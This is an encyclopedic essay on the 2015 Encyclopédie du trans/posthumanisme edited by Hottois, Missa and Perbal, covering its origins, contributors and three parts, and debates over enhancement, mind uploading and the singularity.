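# The Encyclopédie du trans/posthumanisme (2015), edited by Gilbert Hottois, Jean-Noël Missa and Laurence Perbal

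## Who made the Encyclopédie and how it is arranged

The *Encyclopédie du trans/posthumanisme. L'humain et ses préfixes* ("Encyclopedia of Trans/posthumanism: The Human and Its Prefixes") is a French-language reference work about the alteration of human beings by technology. It covers the philosophical debate, the techniques, and the art and fiction that deal with them. Vrin, a Paris philosophy publisher, published it in 2015. Its editors were Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019) and Jean-Noël Missa, both philosophers at the Université libre de Bruxelles, and Laurence Perbal, who had already worked with Missa on the ethics of enhancement. According to a bookseller's eBay listing, *Encyclopedie Du Trans/Posthumanisme*, it is a 512-page paperback in Vrin's series "Pour demain" ("For tomorrow"). Catalogues differ on which half of the title comes first. For example, the Université de Lille's library reading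 list *Le transhumanisme* (2020) has the book under *L'humain et ses préfixes*.

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to extend human capacities and lifespan. Enhancement usually means using medical or other material techniques to improve a person beyond the treatment of illness. A 2009 report for the European Parliament defined it more broadly, as any science-based intervention in the body that aims to improve an individual's performance. Hottois (2013), in *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, called this definition clear and noted that it draws no absolute line between enhancement and therapy.

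In this book, posthumanism mainly means thought about beings that would descend from humans but no longer be human. Other writers use the word for a critique of the idea that humans are at the centre of things. The editors join transhumanism and posthumanism as "trans/posthumanism", with a slash because one may turn into the other. Technoscience is Hottois's word for science and technology as a single activity that changes the world, including humans, rather than merely describing it.

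### From a thesis on language to an encyclopedia

By 2015 Hottois had been writing about the technological future of the species for about forty years. Missa (2022) gives the fullest account of how his thinking developed in *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois*, a speech to the Royal Academy of Belgium. Missa sees one theme throughout Hottois's life, the long-term transformation of humans by technoscience. As a eulogist and co-editor, he has reason to find a single theme, but the passages he quotes from the early work support his reading fairly well.

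In unpublished notes, Hottois recalled "falling" into science fiction at ten or twelve, mostly through cheap paperback series, and trying to write a few stories. He largely stopped reading it when he turned to philosophy, but thought it had already fed the imagination his philosophical work would draw on. Missa writes that Hottois entered university in 1973, at seventeen. The year must be a slip for 1963, because the French national library (BnF) gives his birth year as 1946 and his own notes date his first degree, in Romance philology, to 1963–67.

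In 1976 Hottois defended a doctoral thesis in Brussels on what he called the inflation of language in contemporary philosophy. He argued that the leading philosophers of the time overrated language and symbols and so had little to say about technology. He saw a technique as an operation that changes things, not as a kind of sign, and in that sense as the "other" of language. The thesis contains his first use of the term "techno-science", in a sentence that also includes the word *transhumain*. In that sentence he offers the hypothesis that philosophy has shut out techno-science, together with a cosmos open to transhuman possibilities.

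The thesis also contains a few uses of *posthumain* and *abhumain*. Missa takes all these words to express how brief and transitional the human species is on a cosmic scale. Nearly forty years later, the publisher's description of the Encyclopédie, which the bookseller Blackwell's reproduces, opened with a list of prefixes of the human, from *ab-* to *trans-*. Part of the vocabulary behind the subtitle was therefore in place in 1976, and so was the attitude. Hottois ended the thesis by locating the ultimate dignity of humans in the daring and risk of negating their own nature, but immediately added that he did not mean to exalt this.

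A shortened version of the thesis appeared in 1979 (Missa's text implies 1978, but his footnote and the BnF give 1979). *Le signe et la technique* ("The sign and technique"), a condensation with a preface by Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technological society, followed in 1984 and established Hottois's international reputation. In it he proposed that a "techno-evolution" was succeeding biological evolution. He saw humanity as a *species technica*, malleable and without a fixed essence, whose possible forms nobody can anticipate. Even a good forecast of today's research could not predict later techniques, because they will rest on knowledge that does not yet exist.

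In his 1984 book, Hottois wrote that carrying out everything technology permits could end in a rebuilt species with no moral experience. He also doubted that criteria internal to the human form of life could be used to judge a future that might lead beyond it. Despite these doubts about ethics, he spent most of the next two decades on bioethics.

According to Missa, Hottois turned to bioethics because of Belgian politics. Wivina Demeester, secretary of state for public health, was planning a national conference on bioethics for 1987 and wanted every current of opinion represented. Only the Catholic universities had done sustained work on the subject, so she needed a secular voice and asked Hottois. In 1986 he and Charles Susanne founded the CRIB, the interdisciplinary bioethics research centre in Brussels. He later sat on Belgium's national bioethics committee from 1996 to 2010 and on the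 European Commission's ethics group. He still had doubts about theory, and in committee he favoured pragmatic consensus. This meant accepting that technoscience will change people and societies, and negotiating the changes so that they cause as little suffering and allow as much flourishing as possible.

Two reference works came out of those years. Hottois edited *Les mots de la bioéthique* (1993), an "encyclopedic vocabulary", with Marie-Hélène Parizeau. He then edited the *Nouvelle encyclopédie de bioéthique* with Missa, who dates it to 2002 in his text and 2001 in his footnote. The 2015 volume was Hottois's third encyclopedic work and his second with Missa.

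Hottois began returning to the older theme in 2002, when he published *Species Technica*, a science-fiction novel he had written in about a fortnight at Easter 1981. Its hero is a theorist of the technological mutation of humans. The novel came out in "Pour demain", Hottois's own series at Vrin, where the Encyclopédie later appeared. A review in La Vie des idées (2018) places the Encyclopédie between two books that Hottois wrote alone, the short *Le transhumanisme est-il un humanisme ?* (2014) and the long study *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes*. Missa dates the second book to 2018, but Vrin's contents pages give 2017. The review went online on 25 January 2018, so the book probably came out around the turn of the year.

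### The other editors and the contributors

Missa trained as a physician and has a doctorate in philosophy. The author's note to Missa (2013) lists him as co-director of the CRIB. Much of his work concerns enhancement, with sport as the test case. He and the French scholar Pascal Nouvel edited *Philosophie du dopage* (2011), a collection of papers on doping in sport.

Perbal had worked in this area since at least 2009, when she and Missa wrote the introduction (Missa 2009) to *Enhancement*, a collective volume on the ethics and philosophy of enhancement medicine. That volume looks like a small-scale trial of the Encyclopédie because it already covers science fiction, medicine and philosophy together. It opens with two chapters on science fiction, one by Hottois and one by Gérard Klein. The next chapters discuss what to call the modification of healthy people and whether it belongs to medicine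 at all, and later ones deal with amphetamines, doping, elite sport and genetics. Four of its fifteen authors, Missa, Perbal, Hottois and Jérôme Goffette, also worked on the 2015 book.

Christophe Den Tandt, who wrote on science fiction, and Chloé Pirson, who wrote on art, also came from the editors' own university in Brussels. The editors had ties outside Belgium too. Jean-Yves Goffi, who taught philosophy and logic in Grenoble, wrote a chapter of the 2009 volume. The BnF library record *Jean-Yves Goffi* credits him with a 1988 book on the philosophy of technology and with the preface to Hottois's later study of transhumanism. The three editors and Goffette, at least, had been publishing together on enhancement for years. Such collaboration helps a reference work keep its terms consistent. It can also narrow the range of disagreement, although earlier collaboration does not prove that it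 did so here.

Three contributors can be matched to what they wrote:

| Contributor | Entry or chapter | Pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jérôme Goffette | "Anthropotechnie (ou anthropotechnique) et Human Enhancement" | 17–25 |
| Christophe Den Tandt | "Cyberpunk" | 353–62 |
| Chloé Pirson | "Art et Bio-corps" | not given |

The first match rests on a citation in an exhibition catalogue from the Belgian design centre CID Grand-Hornu, and the second on the author's own copy, Den Tandt (2014), in *Cyberpunk*. The third needs some interpretation, because the book and chapter titles seem to be swapped in the Brussels university repository's record for Pirson (2013), in *Humain, Post-Humain, Trans-humain*. The record gives "Art et Bio-corps" as the book title and "Humain, Post-Humain, Trans-humain: L'homme et ses préfixes" as the chapter title, but the longer title is plainly an early version of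 the Encyclopédie's.

The same record lists the work as forthcoming from Vrin in 2013. Den Tandt's copy dates the finished book to 2014, and it came out in 2015. The title also changed before publication, with *l'homme* ("man") becoming *l'humain* ("the human").

### The three parts

The first part, "Philosophie et éthique", covers the philosophical debate. According to the description at Blackwell's, its entries follow the conceptual vocabulary of the main trans/posthumanist authors and their direct critics. Judging by its page numbers, Goffette's entry belongs here. "Anthropotechnie" is a name for the technical modification of human beings, and Goffette had already contrasted it with medicine in the title of his chapter in the 2009 volume. The choice of word matters because calling such modification "enhancement medicine" partly concedes that it is a matter for doctors.

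The second part, "Technoscience et médecine d'amélioration", surveys the biomedical sciences and techniques that bear on transhumanism, and separates what people already do from what is probable and what is only speculation. The third, "Techniques, arts et science-fiction", covers the exchange between technoscience and artistic creation, mainly in science fiction. It is unusual for a philosophical encyclopedia to give fiction one of its three parts, but unsurprising given Hottois's lifelong attachment to science fiction. According to Missa, Hottois valued the genre because it confronts readers with every imaginable future and so helps them think about one that is still open.

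Den Tandt's entry on cyberpunk is a good example of the length and style of a contribution. Den Tandt defines cyberpunk as a subgenre of science fiction about the existential and social impact of information technology, then covers the origin of the name, the founding texts of the 1980s and the genre's debts to earlier science fiction. Den Tandt then argues that cyberpunk brings together two currents that ought not to mix.

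Den Tandt's "Cyberpunk" connects the fiction with both realism and postmodernism. The realism is in the novels' depiction of a near future where a few large companies own the networks and commerce extends into bodies, even to artificial humans with serial numbers on their chromosomes. The postmodernism dissolves any firm boundary between human and machine. Den Tandt judges the result ambivalent, neither utopian nor anti-utopian, and finds in it a hope of escaping mortality that conflicts with its realism. The entry is an essay that takes a position rather than a dictionary definition, and it ends with a bibliography of more than fifty items. Goffette's entry is nine pages long and Den Tandt's is ten. If these lengths are typical, the volume has about fifty entries. The page numbers would also fit an alphabetical order within each part, with "Anthropotechnie" near the start of the first and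 "Cyberpunk" near the start of the third.

Vrin describes the *Encyclopédie* as combining conceptual analysis, technoscientific extrapolation and speculative imagination without confusing them. Hottois set himself a similar rule in his article *Esquisse d'une caractérisation philosophique du transhumanisme* (2015). He accepted that imagining the future can inspire, but wanted to avoid short-term prophecy and enthusiasm that amounts to a list of coming inventions.

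The book's approach to ethics is more unusual. According to its description, it sits at the boldest fringes of bioethics and neither sets ethical questions aside nor focuses on them. An entry on a memory drug, for example, could discuss fairness or safety without centring on whether to permit the drug. The editors had already produced a bioethics encyclopedia, so they presumably chose deliberately not to focus on ethics here.

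Hottois's writings suggest a motive for the Encyclopédie. In a 2013 article, he compared American and European official reports on enhancement. A 2002 American report, sponsored by the National Science Foundation, promoted the improvement of human performance with an optimism that irritated him. A 2003 report from President George W. Bush's bioethics council rejected enhancement in the name of human nature and dignity. A 2004 European report proposed that researchers in the humanities and social sciences work alongside the development of new technologies and steer it toward shared values, and it limited technical intervention in the body to therapy.

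Hottois complained that the European approach based its ethics on an outdated picture of humans, which took account of history but hardly of evolution. An encyclopedia organised around ethics would risk fixing that picture before the discussion began, though a different arrangement could leave too little room for objections of principle. In the same article, Hottois declined to revisit the objections of those who reject enhancement absolutely, on grounds he called "theological, metaphysical, irrational or false". He discussed only the ethical, social and political difficulties raised by people basically sympathetic to transhumanism. The Encyclopédie's stated scope is wider, since its first part also covers the vocabulary of transhumanism's direct critics.

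## Where the book draws the line between transhumanism and posthumanism

According to the publisher's description, reproduced by Blackwell's, supporters of transhumanism like to present the technical improvement of humans as a continuation of the Enlightenment's progressive humanism. But an improved human is also a transformed one, and could move further and further from the ordinary human condition. Transhumanism therefore risks turning, "brutalement ou imperceptiblement" (abruptly or imperceptibly), into posthumanism. The resulting beings would be as remote from humans as humans are from fossil forms of life. The description adds that posthumanism comes close to nihilism and apocalyptic imagination.

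The argument depends on the step from "improved" to "transformed". To call a change an improvement, people need a standard that stays fixed while the person changes. A better memory, for example, is better at something people already want a memory to do. A transformation needs no such standard. An imperceptible slide is probably easiest to understand as a series of small changes, each an improvement to the people who chose it, that could add up to beings whose idea of "better" the first people in the series would not recognise.

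### What would count as crossing the line

The posthumans of the description descend from humans, so only their foreignness can mark the line, and foreignness comes in degrees. Missa quotes a later version of the fossil comparison, in which Hottois writes that the very distant trans/posthuman future will differ from us as much as we differ from the life of the Palaeozoic, an era that ended about 250 million years ago. An unbroken chain of parents and offspring connects humans to the animals of that era. At no point in it did parents of one species have offspring of another, and the difference appears only between distant points. An ethics committee could not use this kind of criterion to decide whether a particular implant crosses the line. The criterion implies only that enough changes, over a long enough time, would do so.

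Other authors draw the line elsewhere. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Hottois summarises him, a posthuman results from any "extreme" enhancement, so a living person could become one. Thierry Hoquet, a French philosopher, bases the distinction on material. According to a review of his book in La Vie des idées (2021), his transhumans inherit evolution and prolong it, while his posthumans reject biological matter as obsolete. Someone who kept a biological body but lived in good health for five hundred years might be posthuman for Bostrom and transhuman for Hoquet, but not nearly foreign enough to fit the Encyclopédie's description of a posthuman.

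Hottois had also tried a different criterion in a footnote to his 2013 article. He wrote that enhancing individuals leads towards the transhuman, while strong, conscious and autonomous artificial intelligence leads rather towards the posthuman, or at least towards people who depend on the intelligent systems around them. He found both prospects worrying. This criterion does not fit the 2015 description well, because a machine descends from humans only if manufacture counts as descent. According to the foreword to a lecture by the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2023), usage of the two terms is still not settled.

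### How Hottois sorts the currents

In August 2015 Hottois gave a lecture in Bogotá that classified the field's main authors. The published text, *Visages du trans/posthumanisme a la lumiere de la question de l'humanisme* (2015), is separate from the Encyclopédie, which came out the same year, and gives one editor's view of the field.

The word "transhumanism" had a milder meaning at first. The British biologist Julian Huxley introduced it in 1957, in the opening essay of *New Bottles for New Wine*, as a name for the belief that humanity as a whole can transcend itself. Hottois shows that Huxley meant it as shorthand for "evolutionary humanism", a phrase he had used for years. The index of Huxley's book lists pages under "transhumanism" from the closing essay, "Evolutionary Humanism", where the new word does not appear. Huxley held that mind is part of nature, that natural selection has produced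 progress without aiming at it, and that humans must now continue that progress, mainly through education and psychological techniques.

Huxley's formula was "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Hottois finds this talk of transcendence rather inflated for a programme that, without its evolutionary frame, amounts to fairly ordinary progress. But Huxley also wrote that the new kind of existence would differ from ours as ours differs from Peking Man's, and Hottois takes this as a hint that bodies and genes would change too. Peking Man belonged to our own genus, so Huxley was imagining a much smaller distance than the Encyclopédie describes.

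Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, had already used *transhumain* in a text of 1950. Unlike Huxley, he thought evolution had a goal. In his account, matter gradually becomes spirit, individuals join in one planetary consciousness, and humanity finally leaves the material universe for God at the "Omega Point". Technology helps at first, and Teilhard thought that radio and television networks might anticipate a direct tuning of brains to one another. Hottois objects that God eventually has to take over, and that at this point Teilhard abandons science and reason altogether. He concludes that present-day transhumanism goes back chiefly to Huxley, though he notes that the philosopher Eric Steinhart interprets Teilhard in transhumanist terms.

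The lecture then turns to whether nature sets a limit. The Japanese bioethicist Ryuichi Ida argues that humans form a unity with other living things, and that people should respect this unity instead of intervening against nature. Bostrom and his co-author Anders Sandberg try to save what is sound in this appeal to the "wisdom of nature". They ask anyone who proposes an enhancement to explain first why evolution has not already produced it, and they accept three kinds of answer:

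- The environment has changed. Genes for storing fat helped people through famines and now contribute to obesity.
- Our values have changed. Universal compassion was of little use, and perhaps a handicap, in a violent struggle for survival.
- Evolution could never have built the thing. Its biochemistry cannot produce a titanium exoskeleton.

Hottois treats this as a way to separate good enhancements from uncertain or inadvisable ones. In his view, transhumanists agree with Ida that humans belong to nature, but reject the idea that nature is static and harmonious. However, the test does little to separate transhumanism from posthumanism, because the third answer allows exactly those changes that evolution could never have made, and these seem the most likely to take people far from any existing form of human life.

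Andy Clark, a philosopher of mind, doubts that there was ever a purely natural human to depart from. A person who regularly uses a stick comes to feel things at its tip, and the brain reorganises to include the stick. Clark thinks the same can happen with memory aids, implants and eventually a "smart" city that adapts to each inhabitant. He concludes that humans are natural cyborgs and that language was their first technology. He still holds that embodiment is essential, though negotiable.

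Hottois thinks Clark has sketched the anthropology that underlies trans/posthumanism, which fits his long-standing complaint that philosophers put language above technique. But he finds Clark too confident about devices that become "transparent" in use. The more smoothly these devices run, the less their users know about how they work, who controls them and what else they can do. If Clark is right about human beings, using technology cannot in itself make anyone posthuman, and the line has to depend on which technologies people adopt and who controls them.

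N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar, means something else by the posthuman. She attacks a posthumanism that grew out of cybernetics and early artificial intelligence. On this view, the individual owns a body and information exists without one, which makes mind uploading look plausible. She sees it as an extreme form of liberal individualism. In her own posthumanism, she gives up the free, self-possessed individual, regards knowledge and decisions as distributed among people and machines, and accepts finitude as a condition of being human. In this sense humans have always been posthuman, because the autonomous individual of liberal theory never existed. Hottois calls her position clearly anti-transhumanist, because transhumanists want to fight finitude, including death, by every technoscientific means.

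Andrew Pickering, who studies the history and sociology of science, also distinguishes two kinds of posthumanism. "Teleological" posthumanism changes the body but keeps the modern rational mind as its goal. His examples include the original cyborg of 1960, which Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline imagined for space travel. "Experimental" posthumanism, which Pickering takes from the science fiction of Olaf Stapledon and Philip K. Dick, could alter perception, emotion, bodies and society with no known destination. Pickering prefers this kind. Hottois treats it fairly but ends the lecture by listing postmodern experimentalism among the temptations to resist, alongside nihilism and fatalism.

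Hottois derives a general distinction from these cases. Transhumanism extends Enlightenment values and applies technology to individuals to serve those values. Posthumanism criticises modernity, and criticises transhumanism as its continuation. Some posthumanists are concerned with cultural and symbolic diversity, while others want technological experiment. Hottois admits that the boundary is not strict, because transhumanists inherit the values of pluralism and individual freedom, which can lead them away from any universal ideal of the human.

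The publisher's description separates present humans from possible future beings, while the lecture mostly separates attitudes to modern humanism. Hayles holds the posthumanist attitude without wanting any new kind of being to exist.

The two lines come closest in Pickering's experimental kind, which drops the Enlightenment standard of improvement and also alters bodies. Hottois observes that trans/posthumanist writers often waver between "improvement" and "transformation", and claim a right to change themselves simply to widen their range of experience. On this reading, people would cross the line when they stopped asking whether a change made anyone better, which could happen long before their descendants looked foreign.

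### Is transhumanism a humanism?

Hottois asked whether transhumanism is a humanism in the title of his short 2014 book. Missa reports his answer that it can be, provided that it does not define the human restrictively and that it recognises the importance of evolution and technoscience. In the lecture, Hottois explains what this would add to older humanisms, which have tried to improve people by symbolic means, such as education and fairer institutions, and have kept material technology outside the body except to heal it. He would allow technology into the body for improvement too. He would also have humanists base moral status on qualities such as sentience and rational behaviour instead of membership of *Homo sapiens*. The sharpest break is over death, which traditional philosophy taught people to accept and transhumanists want to defeat.

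His conditions are that people pursue improvement with the greatest caution and keep in mind humanist values such as individual freedom, tolerance, solidarity, equality and justice.

The definition does little to support Hottois's answer. If nobody may fix what counts as human, hardly any alteration could disqualify transhumanism as a humanism. His answer therefore depends on the values, which he does not make entirely secure. He says that they do not come from technoscience and must guide it, but also that nobody should immunise them against technoscientific approaches. If a drug could change how much solidarity people feel, solidarity would be a weak check on the drug's use. In the abstract of his 2013 article, he called the evolutionary paradigm "dangereux" (dangerous) because people could apply it crudely and end up in a posthuman world that was inhuman and barbaric. He therefore says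 yes only to a moderate transhumanism, "bien compris" (properly understood).

### The best long-term bet

In *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes*, Hottois went further, hypothesising that ethically conscious "anthropotechnique", the technical alteration of humans, is the best long-term bet for the species and its descendants. Missa therefore calls him a transhumanist. Deprez (2018), in *Humain, transhumain*, sees clear sympathy for transhumanism in the book but notes that Hottois never declares himself a transhumanist.

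Much of the reasoning is in the 2015 lecture. Bostrom had described four possible futures: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a permanent plateau, and open-ended trans/posthuman evolution. He thought extinction and open-ended evolution were the most likely over very long periods, since something will eventually disturb any equilibrium. Hottois concluded that thoughtful trans/posthumanism is a rational pessimism and the least bad choice. In a footnote he cited a 2009 essay in whose title Mark Walker called transhumanism "the best bet" for preventing the extinction of civilisation.

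This argument by elimination works only if the four futures are separate, and they are not. Hottois counts technological risks among the causes of extinction, so the techniques that make open-ended evolution possible could also make extinction more likely. He had also held since 1984 that nobody can anticipate what later techniques will do, which makes it hard to rank one bet above another. And if our descendants are as remote from us as we are from Palaeozoic life, it is unclear in what sense their survival would be a success for us.

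The argument also depends heavily on the words "ethically conscious". Deprez objects that transhumanists underestimate competition. When people compete for jobs, the right not to enhance oneself may exist only on paper, and those who refuse may lose their place. In the lecture, Hottois reports that socially minded transhumanists answer the related worry about inequality by saying that the rich will get new techniques first and prices will then fall, provided that markets and democratic politics encourage it. That answers a complaint about access, but cheaper enhancement could well increase the pressure Deprez describes. I think "best bet" is too strong a conclusion, though the argument does support keeping the option open and moving slowly. Missa attributes a similar "modest and prudent" transhumanism to Hottois.

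### The critical posthumanist objection

Critical posthumanists reject the idea that posthumanism is a later stage of transhumanism. In *Humanisme, Post- et trans-*, which does not discuss the Encyclopédie, the cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter insists on a strict distinction between the two. He argues that posthumanism is best understood as a critique of humanism, and not necessarily of the human, while transhumanists believe that technology can take us beyond humanity itself. He attributes the confusion to transhumanists who treat the posthuman as the end result and the transhuman as a stage on the way to it.

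He argues that the prefix "post-" requires first re-examining humanism, finding its contradictions and asking whom it excluded: animals, machines and the rest of the world. In his view, transhumanists skip this work and try to fulfil the liberal promise of autonomy through technology. He also thinks they change the meaning of improvement, from the work humanists wanted people to do on themselves to work done on them. He finds transhumanism incompatible with an ethics that removes humans from the centre and values all life. He points to the microbes in every human body as evidence that there is no self-contained human to perfect.

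Hottois could accept much of this. Like Herbrechter, he rejects a fixed human nature and a moral community limited to one species, and he says that transhumanism continues modern humanism. Neither Clark's natural cyborg nor Herbrechter's body full of microbes is self-contained. Hottois and Herbrechter disagree mainly about what follows from these views. Hottois infers that people may cautiously redesign themselves and should resist death, while Herbrechter infers that they should give up the ambition to master nature and face their responsibilities to other forms of life. In *Vers la deconstruction du transhumanisme*, Herbrechter (2025) adds a political dimension, describing a critical posthumanism that has formed since the 1990s on feminist, decolonial and ecological foundations.

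Herbrechter's demand for strict separation is easier to defend for his own school than for the word "posthuman". In *Posthumanisme Critique*, he concedes that there is no agreement on what the word means, or on whether the "post" refers to the human or to humanism. Carole Guesse found the same confusion in a French collection on the posthuman. In *Préfixes & suffixes de l'humain* (2015), she observed that French-language critics mostly write about the posthuman as a figure and stay close to science fiction, while English-language critics have concentrated on posthumanism as philosophy. She still thought that the posthuman, posthumanism and transhumanism formed one coherent field, since all three come from human imagination combined with technology.

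The slash in the Encyclopédie's title suits the French usage that Guesse describes. It clarifies how enhanced humans relate to their possible descendants, since no visible break need separate them, but it blurs how transhumanists relate to their posthumanist critics, who disagree with the project and are not its outcome. The contents pages of Hottois's later book show that he separated these senses, giving different parts of one chapter to posthumanism as a near-synonym of transhumanism, as a critique of humanism and as an autonomous current concerned with the singularity and superintelligence. The critique gets about fourteen of the chapter's sixty or so pages, and the autonomous current more than twice as many. A reader who came to the Encyclopédie from Hayles or Herbrechter could easily misread "posthumanisme" in its title.

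## From enhancement drugs to artificial intelligence, mind uploading and the singularity

The technologies that might lead from transhumanism to posthumanism are at very different stages of development. Athletes already take drugs to perform better, but nobody has copied a human mind to a computer. According to the description at Blackwell's, the editors' rule for the second part of the book is to separate what people already do, what they will probably be able to do, and what belongs to "projection spéculative et imaginaire" (speculative and imaginary projection).

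These three kinds of claim need different evidence. Trials and observation can settle claims about what people do now. A claim that something will probably become possible needs an argument based on current research. A speculation only has to be consistent with what is known, so the list of speculations has no obvious end.

In his 2013 article, Hottois listed some of the examples in the 2002 American report on human performance: direct interfaces between brains and machines for industry, research and combat, implantable sense organs, exoskeletons, and techniques for improving memory and even emotion. He thought several were clearly science fiction, yet they appeared among the rest as things that nobody should rule out in the longer term. The report defends this openness on the grounds that scientists should sometimes explore even unreasonable ideas, because they can eventually use experiments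 to tell the good ones from the bad. That may be a sensible way to choose research projects, but it does not help readers learn what exists today.

### The entries on doping and life extension

Missa wrote at least two of the entries on enhancement, "Dopage" ("Doping", pages 241–246) and "Prolongation de la vie" ("Life extension", pages 311–330), according to the publications list of the editors' research centre, the Université libre de Bruxelles' *Cyborg Bibliothèque*. Judging by their subjects and page numbers, both are in the second part. The entry on life extension is more than three times as long as the one on doping, a subject on which Missa had already co-edited a book.

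The same list has ten entries by another Brussels philosopher, P.-F. Daled, including "Normal/pathologique", "Santé/maladie" ("Health/illness"), "Surhomme" (Nietzsche's "overman") and "Superman". They are still listed as forthcoming, dated 2012, with Hottois as sole editor, so some may never have appeared.

None of these titles concerns artificial intelligence, mind uploading or the singularity. It has not been established which entries deal with those subjects, who wrote them or what they say. The Brussels list covers only a few scholars, so the absence of these subjects from it is not evidence that the book omits them. The entries could also be outside the second part, whose stated subject is biomedical science and technique. Den Tandt's "Cyberpunk", for example, which discusses information technology, is in the third part.

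### Applying the rule

The table applies the rule to six technologies as they stand today. The examples are illustrations and do not come from the Encyclopédie.

| Technology | Done now | Probably possible | Speculative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doping | Athletes inject EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells | Athletes alter their own genes for a similar effect | Parents design a child for one sport |
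| Cognitive enhancers | Healthy people take stimulants to stay alert | Drugs reliably improve a healthy memory | Drugs make possible kinds of thought that no human has had |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Paralysed people move a cursor or their own arm through an implant | Many patients use such implants at home | Healthy people exchange thoughts directly |
| Life extension | Medicine raises average lifespan | Drugs slow some part of ageing | Nobody dies of age or disease |
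| Artificial intelligence | Programs outperform people at many intellectual tasks | Programs outperform people at most of them | Machines redesign themselves until people can no longer understand them |
| Mind uploading | Researchers map the wiring of small animal brains | Researchers map much larger brains | A copied human mind runs on a computer |

Each technology has entries in every column, so the rule works better on claims than on whole technologies. The claim that brain–computer interfaces exist is true for some paralysed patients but misleading if applied to soldiers. Fourneret, Hébert and Yvert, in *Les neuroprothèses pour l'humain*, place brain implants between therapy and augmentation. They cite, among others, Leigh Hochberg's team, which enabled a paralysed man to move a cursor in 2006, and Bolu Ajiboye's team, which enabled another to move his own arm and hand in 2017. Both implants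 required brain surgery. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy person who wants to work faster has much less reason to, so success in therapy does not show that enhancement by the same device is imminent.

The row on artificial intelligence goes out of date fastest. AI has advanced so much since 2015 that anyone using a classification from that year would have to redo that row, but could leave the row on doping mostly unchanged.

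The rule's weak point is the word "probably", because the publisher's description gives no period of time. Few of the items in the last column look probable within ten years, but many might within a million, which is closer to the timescale Hottois preferred. The rule only works if "probably" means likely on the basis of research that has already begun. The description partly supports this reading, since it also distinguishes "technoscientific extrapolation" from "speculative imagination".

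### Why Hottois took mind uploading seriously

In his 2017 book, Hottois noted that people often dismiss the digitisation of the human mind as far-fetched. He nevertheless called it "centrale dans le posthumanisme" (central in posthumanism), as Deprez reports. Hottois could say this without believing that uploading would ever work, because the claim is about the idea's importance within posthumanist thought.

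The remark, on page 113 of Hottois's book, is in a section on the struggle against finitude and death. The section's title distinguishes "amortality" from immortality. Deprez explains that an amortal person would not die of disease or old age but could still die in an accident. Uploading seems to offer more, because a stored copy could survive the destruction of the body. It would also take the project beyond medicine, since there would no longer be a patient to treat.

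Whether the copy would be the same person is a separate question, which Missa had worked on years before the Encyclopédie. In 2000 he contributed a chapter on the fusion, fission and replication of brains, "Is it safe to push the green button?", to a collection on philosophy and science fiction that Hottois edited. The title recalls a thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Hottois's book lists among the precursors of transhumanism. A traveller presses a green button, and a machine scans and destroys their body, then builds an exact replica on Mars. If the machine leaves the original alive, there are two people with the same memories, but they cannot both be the same person as the traveller who pressed the button.

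Uploading raises the same difficulty. Some philosophers hold that memories and character make a person who they are, so an upload might count as survival. Others hold that a person is a living body, so an upload is only a very good likeness. Both camps could agree on every technical detail, so sorting uploading by technical feasibility doesn't settle whether the person survives.

According to Deprez, Hottois says several times that experiment, and not theoretical debate alone, will have to resolve the questions transhumanism raises. That is plausible for a memory drug, since a trial can show whether it improves recall, but much less convincing for uploading. A successful copy would remember the original's life and sincerely claim to be the same person whether or not the original had survived, so no test of the copy's behaviour could settle whether the original had.

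### The singularity

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Kammerer's *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique* (2013) explains the reasoning clearly in French, drawing mainly on the Australian philosopher David Chalmers. The basic idea goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. If people build a machine more intelligent than any human, it will also be better than they are at designing machines. It can then build a machine more intelligent than itself, which can do the same in turn. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

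Chalmers adds a "speed explosion". Processor speed has tended to double with about every two years of human work. If machines take over the work and think faster after each doubling, each doubling will take less time than the last. If the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Kammerer accepts that infinite speed may be physically impossible, but he thinks the outcome would still be an intelligence unlike anything people can now conceive of.

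Kammerer notes that the first superior intelligence could be a separate machine, but could also result from artificially enhancing existing humans. In that case, the two routes that Hottois separated in 2013, enhancement and strong AI, would meet.

Kammerer also notes that most philosophical discussion of the singularity, especially in French, had treated it as a kind of prophecy to interpret, instead of asking whether it might happen. Hottois went beyond interpretation in his 2017 book. The contents pages list sections on Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the term, on the debate about his idea, and on the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. They then list a long section on Nick Bostrom, covering the routes to superintelligence, the danger that one such system could dominate the world, and how people might control it. That section ends with a discussion of "vraisemblance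 et risques" (plausibility and risks). Missa also took up the subject in a 2024 chapter on AI, existential risk and "longtermism", the view that the very long-term future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

### Can anyone put a date on it?

Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will occur in 2045. Deprez describes the "human 2.0" that Kurzweil expects that year as immortal, with nanorobots in place of organs. Hottois distrusted such forecasts and set a rule against short-term prophecy in *Esquisse d'une caractérisation philosophique du transhumanisme*. He also denied that transhumanism is a utopia, because the improvement it seeks has no end point and nobody has defined it in advance. Deprez doubts that this applies to Kurzweil.

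Hottois's main argument dates from 1984. Missa (2021), in *Gilbert Hottois y "Species Technica"*, shows that one of its targets was Alvin Toffler, the American author of *Future Shock*, who had urged humanity to take conscious control of its own evolution. Hottois found this naive. People could steer evolution only if they knew beforehand what each experiment would do to human beings, and technoscience would then no longer be inventive. He thought they could not know this, because later techniques will rest on knowledge that does not yet exist.

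Hottois called the resulting opacity of the future a "cosmic wall" in his thesis and "black transcendence" in his 1984 book. His favourite way of making people feel it was to ask what will become of humanity in a million years, a question he thought had no satisfactory answer. Missa believes that trans/posthumanism should be considered on the timescale of biological, geological and cosmic evolution, and that short-term thinking leads transhumanists into militancy and utopianism.

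This is a strong argument against describing future inventions in detail. Someone who could fully describe a future technique would already have invented most of it. Kurzweil's description of nanorobot organs is vulnerable to this argument because the organs depend on techniques nobody has.

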